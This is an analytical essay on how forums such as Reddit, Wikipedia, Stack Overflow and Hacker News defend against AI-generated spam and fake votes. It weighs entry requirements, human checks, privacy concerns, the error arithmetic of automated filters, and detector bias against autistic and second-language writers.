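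The number of new questions on Stack Overflow was already falling, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024, a drop of 76%, according to figures cited by Pang and colleagues. Moderators' workload may therefore have eased simply because people were asking chatbots instead. That is hardly a success for moderation, since the people who left could also have answered questions, voted and reported bad posts. Pang and colleagues note that the company was cutting staff in 2023 because of falling engagement, and they think AI sped up the decline but was not its only cause.

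The ban itself may have done harm. Lloyd and colleagues cite research that found that the number and quality of questions and answers fell after sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, banned generative AI. The ban's effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which arrived at almost the same time.

### Faster deletion on Wikipedia

Wikipedia relies on volunteers in much the same way, although it has no votes that raise or lower articles. When editors disagree about whether to delete an article, they normally discuss it for at least seven days. That much care is reasonable for a page that somebody spent an evening writing, but it is a lot of work to deal with one that a chatbot produced in a minute.

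In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators, its senior volunteers, delete AI-written pages without a discussion if the pages show clear signs that nobody reviewed the model's output before posting it. These signs include sentences that the chatbot addressed to its user, such as an offer to expand the article, and references to books or papers that do not exist.

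An administrator can spot a leftover chatbot remark in seconds and check whether a book exists in a few minutes at most. Few honest writers would leave such marks, so the rule should produce fewer false positives than judging by style. It avoids the argument that divided Stack Overflow, because administrators do not have to decide whether a smooth paragraph sounds machine-written.

The rule catches only careless people. Anyone can delete the chatbot's remarks before posting, and newer models invent fewer references, so these signs will probably become rarer. But a person who looks up every reference to avoid deletion has done some of the checking that a volunteer would otherwise have to do.

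## Entry requirements, human checks and automated filters

Wikipedia's deletion rule saves time, but a volunteer still has to open each page. A forum can act earlier by restricting who can post or vote, or by having software check posts before anyone sees them. An entry requirement is a condition an account must meet before it can post or vote, such as a minimum account age or karma score.

| Measure | What it mainly improves | Whom it stops | How it fails |
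|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | Fewer fake votes, less junk | People who open an account to spam the same day | Spammers open accounts in advance or buy old ones |
| Minimum karma | Fewer fake votes, less junk | Accounts that have never written anything readers liked | A language model writes comments that earn karma |
| Posting limit | More votes per post | One account that posts in bulk | One party uses many accounts |
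| Invitation | Fewer fake accounts | Strangers, including honest ones | One careless member lets a spammer in |
| Fee | Fewer fake accounts | Anyone who needs thousands of cheap accounts | The spam earns more than the fee |
| Human check | Fewer fake votes | Software with nobody attending to it | A person passes the check and software does the rest |
| Software filter | More votes per post, less work for moderators | Posts and accounts that resemble known junk | Spammers change what they post, and honest people resemble junk |

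Few of these measures help voters judge what they read. A karma minimum for voting may help a little, because it limits voting to people whose own posts the community liked. Hacker News, for example, has long required about 500 karma to downvote comments.

### Account age and karma

Suppose a forum makes new accounts wait 30 days before posting, and a spammer loses ten accounts a day to bans. If the spammer opens ten accounts a day, the rule delays the spam by 30 days. After that, ten accounts become old enough to post each day, replacing the banned ones, and the spam continues as if there were no rule. Each honest newcomer still has to wait the full 30 days.

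The rule still stops spammers who haven't planned ahead, and it gives site staff a month to notice a batch of similar accounts. But a company can buy an old account, as Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out. Karma minimums are also weaker because software can now earn karma, as it did in the Zurich experiment.

Even a requirement that spammers can meet may make spam less profitable. Suppose that replacing a banned account costs a spammer $2 in time or money, and each spam post earns 10 cents. An account then has to make 20 posts to break even, so spammers lose money on a forum that usually bans such accounts after five. If a new account cost one cent, a single post would make a profit. Entry requirements therefore work best alongside quick bans.

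In 2025, one Reddit moderator proposed that accounts should be at least a year old before they could hide their posting histories, to "increase the $ cost of bot farming". Bot farms had begun using a new privacy feature to hide their histories from moderators, according to PPC Land (2026).

Effort and expense deter people less when one successful post is worth a lot. Some companies now post on Reddit in the hope that chatbots will repeat their claims as the opinion of ordinary users. A marketer told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that her agency keeps posting new material so that chatbots can still quote some of it after Reddit removes the rest. Entry requirements also don't stop a marketer who moderates the community, and she said some clients had done well by creating communities of their own.

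### Posting limits, invitations and fees

A posting limit applies to each account, so someone with many accounts can get around it, just as one person could run several agents on Moltbook.

Restricting where members can discuss a subject avoids this problem. In late May 2026 the moderators of r/Biohackers, a large community for supplements and do-it-yourself biology (Mashable, *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem*, 2026), stopped accepting separate posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Members now have to discuss them in weekly threads (Tech Newsday, *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, 2026). The moderators said companies selling these products had been secretly spamming the community to influence chatbots (404 Media, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

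Sellers can no longer fill the new page with posts on these two subjects, however many accounts they have. They can still fill the weekly threads or promote their products in comments elsewhere. Honest members with questions about hormone therapy, meanwhile, now have to compete for attention inside one long thread.

Invitations make existing members responsible for newcomers. Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers, admits people by invitation and publishes a tree of who invited whom. If several spammers trace back to the same member, moderators can check the other accounts that member invited. But someone who knows no members may be unable to join. This is tolerable for a club of programmers but would defeat the purpose of a forum where strangers ask for home-repair advice.

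Other forums ask newcomers to write an application, which used to take some effort to fake. Kyle Kingsbury, who helps run a server on the social network Mastodon, suspects that a spam campaign used a language model to study the server and write a plausible application. Kingsbury wrote, "I don't know how to run a community forum in this future" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Kingsbury has no time to screen out regular attempts of this kind, and worries that wrongly refusing a real person would cut them off from a small community.

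A fee is harder to get round because each account adds to the cost. MetaFilter, a discussion site, introduced a one-time $5 fee for new members in 2004. At that price, 1,000 fake accounts cost $5,000, whereas waiting 30 days takes no longer for 1,000 accounts than for one. But a company selling an expensive supplement could afford a few accounts. A fee also shuts out people who can't spare the money or pay online, and those who do pay may have to give a payment company their name.

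### Reddit's March 2026 policy

Reddit has no such barrier across the site. Its communities set their own minimums for account age and karma, and the company concentrates on accounts that look automated. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced labels for permitted automated accounts, checks on suspicious accounts and easier ways to report bots. Reddit would also continue to remove harmful accounts.

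Help Net Security reported that Reddit labels automated accounts "Developer Platform App" if they were built with its own tools and "App" if they were not. Developers can register their accounts, and Reddit also labels some that it has identified itself. A spammer has no reason to register, so the labels mainly help readers recognise well-behaved bots. Moderators who run a script for routine tasks could also get the label, even if they write every comment by hand, so Reddit encourages people to use a separate account for automation.

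Reddit removes an average of about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees what they post. PPC Land first presented this as part of a new effort, then corrected its article to say that removals had long been at this level. That is about 36.5 million accounts a year, on a site with about 121 million daily users. But the number of removals is little guide to how many bots remain, because spammers can replace a removed account within minutes, and a thousand spammers who each lose 100 accounts a day would produce the same total.

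Huffman said human checks would be "rare" and would not affect most users, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The first checks used passkeys and Apple's Face ID. A passkey is a login stored on a device. The owner normally unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or touch.

### What a human check proves

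Checking that a person is present does not show that each account belongs to a different person. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026) quotes Huffman as saying in an interview that Face ID "actually just proves there's a person there". One person could therefore pass the check for 50 accounts, which would take just over eight minutes at ten seconds each.

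Human checks would still be a nuisance for a large bot farm. If Reddit checked 10,000 accounts every day, the owner would need almost 28 hours of human work a day to pass. But a farm whose accounts never looked suspicious would avoid the checks.

Reddit is also considering World ID, which scans people's faces with a device called the Orb. The service is meant to show that each user is a different person without revealing their name. Reddit has not proposed checking everyone, but if every voter had to pass this check, one party could no longer cast fifty votes through fifty accounts, and many more forums could keep fake votes below the one-third limit.

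Neither kind of proof would stop people from posting AI-written text. Someone can pass a face scan and then paste in a chatbot's answer. The Zurich researchers reviewed each comment by hand before posting it, so a person was there to pass any check. Paid voters would also pass, since each is a real, separate person.

Reddit does not claim to have solved the problem of AI text. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, called AI-assisted writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and left communities to make their own rules. He also argued that voting and moderators gave Reddit better defences than most sites against low-quality posts. He noted that "before there was AI slop, there was slop", which is true, although people had to write the earlier posts themselves.

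The opposite mistake is to treat a person as a bot. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, studied Reddit users who repeatedly posted the mushroom emoji as an in-joke. People also post repetitively by hand for fun, so a system that looks for bot-like behaviour could easily flag them.

### The privacy objection

Many people use Reddit because they can be anonymous there, and they may not want to scan their face to keep an account. Several users said they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory. Alexis Ohanian, Reddit's co-founder, thought something had to be done about fake content but wrote, "I just don't know how to sell face-scanning to redditors".

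The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to rules that make people hand over sensitive information to use ordinary online services. EFF (2026) made this argument about age checks on the chat service Discord, which has since delayed their global rollout. Discord also said that Persona, one of its first partners, did not meet its new requirement that estimating a person's age from their face run entirely on the user's device. Age checks and human checks have different aims, but both can depend on an outside company handling face scans properly.

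Reddit replies that it only wants to know that a person is using the account. It prefers outside services that keep the check separate from the account. Huffman promised that no system would reveal users' real identities to Reddit, or their usernames and activity to anyone else. He called government ID the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option, and Reddit would use it only where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia.

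This mostly addresses the fear that Reddit would build a list linking names to accounts, if its partners do as Reddit says. It helps less when the software wrongly suspects someone who can't or won't pass the check. One user said she lost an Instagram account after it was flagged as automated. She sent in videos of herself but never got the account back, and she had no person to appeal to. Reddit also plans to use readers' complaints as evidence that an account is a bot, so people could report someone just because they dislike that person's views. Huffman's post described no specific safeguards against this.

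### What Reddit's filters caught

Reddit's automated spam systems start checking an account as soon as somebody opens it, and they now use language models to look for coordinated fake behaviour. In July 2026 Reddit said that the systems caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year and blocked 23 million views of spam a day. According to PPC Land, Huffman's earlier post said "up to" 23 million views, so that figure may be a peak and not an average.

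Reddit also reported that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) compares this with the previous three months, while The Star and Social Media Today both compare it with a year earlier. A year earlier is more likely, because two separate reports agree on it and the Bloomberg article in The Star includes the company's explanation of the figures. The difference matters because a 20% fall every three months would cut exposure by 59% in a year.

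The reports also differ on what Reddit reduced by more than 40%. Social Media Today says it was false positives, while Engadget says it was users' exposure to harmful content. Even if false positives fell that much, honest users would need to know the original rate to tell how often the filter still misjudges them.

As with revoked votes, a rise in detected spam can mean more spam or better detection. Social Media Today interpreted the 23 million blocked views as a significant increase in fake activity, but Huffman had first published that figure only three weeks earlier, so there was no earlier figure to compare it with. Reddit told Bloomberg that it was detecting more spam mainly because its tools had improved.

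The number of posts caught also doesn't measure how much spam gets through. If the 25,000 caught each day are 90% of the spam, about 2,800 a day escape, but if they are 10%, 225,000 do. Reddit's members wrote about 12 million posts and comments a day in late 2025, so the 25,000 were about 0.2% of the total. Moderators and staff removed over 800,000 items a day in the same period, which suggests that the 25,000 covers only part of Reddit's filtering.

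Exposure is a better measure because it reflects what people see. But if Reddit counts only the spam it eventually recognises, this figure also omits spam it never detects. The best check would be to have people judge a random sample of posts that users viewed. If 100 out of 10,000 were spam, the true share would be about 1%, with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points.

The Zurich experiment was a small test of this kind. The researchers said they started with 34 accounts and that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them (62%) from other users within two weeks. The other 13 accounts went on posting for months.

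### How a filter's errors add up

Suppose a filter catches 95% of junk and wrongly flags 2% of honest posts. The results depend heavily on how much of what arrives is junk:

| Junk among 10,000 posts | Junk posts missed | Honest posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Share of junk among posts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 198 | 68% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 50 | 180 | 16% | 0.6% |
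| 50% | 250 | 100 | 2% | 5% |
| 90% | 450 | 20 | 0.2% | 31% |

With 10% junk, the filter misses 50 junk posts and flags 180 honest ones. With 50% junk, it misses 250 junk posts and flags 100 honest ones. On a forum with little junk, most posts it flags are honest, so using it may do more harm than good. At 90% junk, its flags are almost always right, but nearly a third of what readers see is still junk.

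The number of honest posts flagged falls from row to row only because the total is fixed at 10,000. In a real flood, the junk is added to the usual number of honest posts. If honest posts stay at 9,000 a day while junk rises from 1,000 to 9,000, the filter still flags 180 honest posts a day, but the junk posts it misses rise from 50 to 450.

Even so, a filter like this could make voting workable on the invented forum with 1,000 decent posts, 9,000 junk posts and 10,000 votes a day. Only 1,430 posts would pass, so each would get an average of seven votes instead of one. If the votes landed at random, about 950 decent posts would get at least three, compared with 80 without the filter. The filter would also block 20 decent posts.

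To find those 20, moderators would have to review 8,570 flagged posts. At 600 items a day in total, the team of 20 volunteers would need about two weeks to review each day's flags. They would therefore have to trust the filter and review only posts whose writers complained, who could include spammers.

The filter would also catch less junk if spammers learned what passes, so a high catch rate on last year's spam is not much of a guarantee for this year's. If the filter caught 80% of the junk instead of 95%, it would miss 1,800 posts a day, four times as many, and junk would make up 65% of what readers saw. The forum could make the filter stricter, but then it would probably flag more honest posts.

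### Who gets flagged by mistake

Automated filters use patterns in how people write and behave, so they may wrongly flag the same people again and again. If the mistakes were random, someone who writes 50 posts a year would lose about one a year at a 2% error rate.

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested a common complaint from autistic writers that detectors mistake their work for AI. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 communities about autism and 12 general ones with similar personal stories and requests for advice. An AI detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism communities and 1.5% of the others. When they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. After they allowed for differences such as sentence length, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for posts from the autism communities.

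The gap is small in absolute terms, at four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. The comparison is also rough, because Chambers and Kelley could not confirm who was autistic or rule out that some posts were AI-written, and they did not match the two groups closely by topic. They found no support for the usual explanation, that autistic people write more predictably, because posts from the autism communities were about as varied as the others.

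The main limitation is the detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a far weaker model than today's. The results therefore don't show how newer detectors score text by autistic writers. They may still matter in practice, because some tools may be running the 2019 model under a different name. Another free detector the researchers tried gave exactly the same scores.

Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that several popular detectors were more likely to wrongly flag people writing in English as a second language. The detection company Turnitin replied that its own tool wrongly flagged these writers significantly more often only in texts shorter than 300 words. Most forum comments are shorter than that, so these writers could still be flagged for answers they wrote themselves.

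Some forums have rules on AI text that don't rely on a detector. The moderators of Hacker News have told members since 2022 not to post generated comments. LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, suggested in 2025 that people who write with AI spend at least one minute on every 50 words. A 300-word answer would take at least six minutes, which restores some of the effort that writing used to require. But nobody else can see how long the writer spent, so the guideline mostly helps people who already mean well.

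### What newcomers lose

Wikipedia's history suggests that defences against bad contributions can also drive away good contributors. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Aaron Halfaker and colleagues investigated why the English Wikipedia had been losing active editors since 2007. The share of newcomers who edited in good faith had held fairly steady, but experienced editors were rejecting more of newcomers' work, often with software designed to fight vandalism. Newcomers whose first edits were rejected were less likely to stay.

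The study can't prove that rejection made people leave, since those whose edits were rejected may already have been less committed or less skilled. It also examined rejected contributions rather than barriers to contributing. Barriers may do more harm than the records show, because the records don't include people who give up before posting.

More recently, a marketer writing in Search Engine Journal (2026) complained that karma and age minimums had made it "nearly impossible" for new accounts to take part in the Reddit communities that mattered. He had an interest in the matter because he had been trying to set up accounts for companies' employees, so the rules were arguably working as intended. He accepted that moderators had good reason to distrust new accounts. But the same rules apply to someone who joins Reddit to ask about a leaking kitchen ceiling. He welcomed signs that Reddit was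 starting to address the problem.

A forum also needs newcomers to replace the voters it loses. Suppose it has 1,000 active honest voters, and each month it loses 5% of them and gains 50 new ones, so the total stays at 1,000. If a new entry requirement puts off 40% of newcomers, only 30 join each month, and the number of voters falls to about 816 after a year and eventually to 600. Moderators would see the spam drop within days, but they might not notice the missing voters for a year, and by then few would think to blame the entry requirement.
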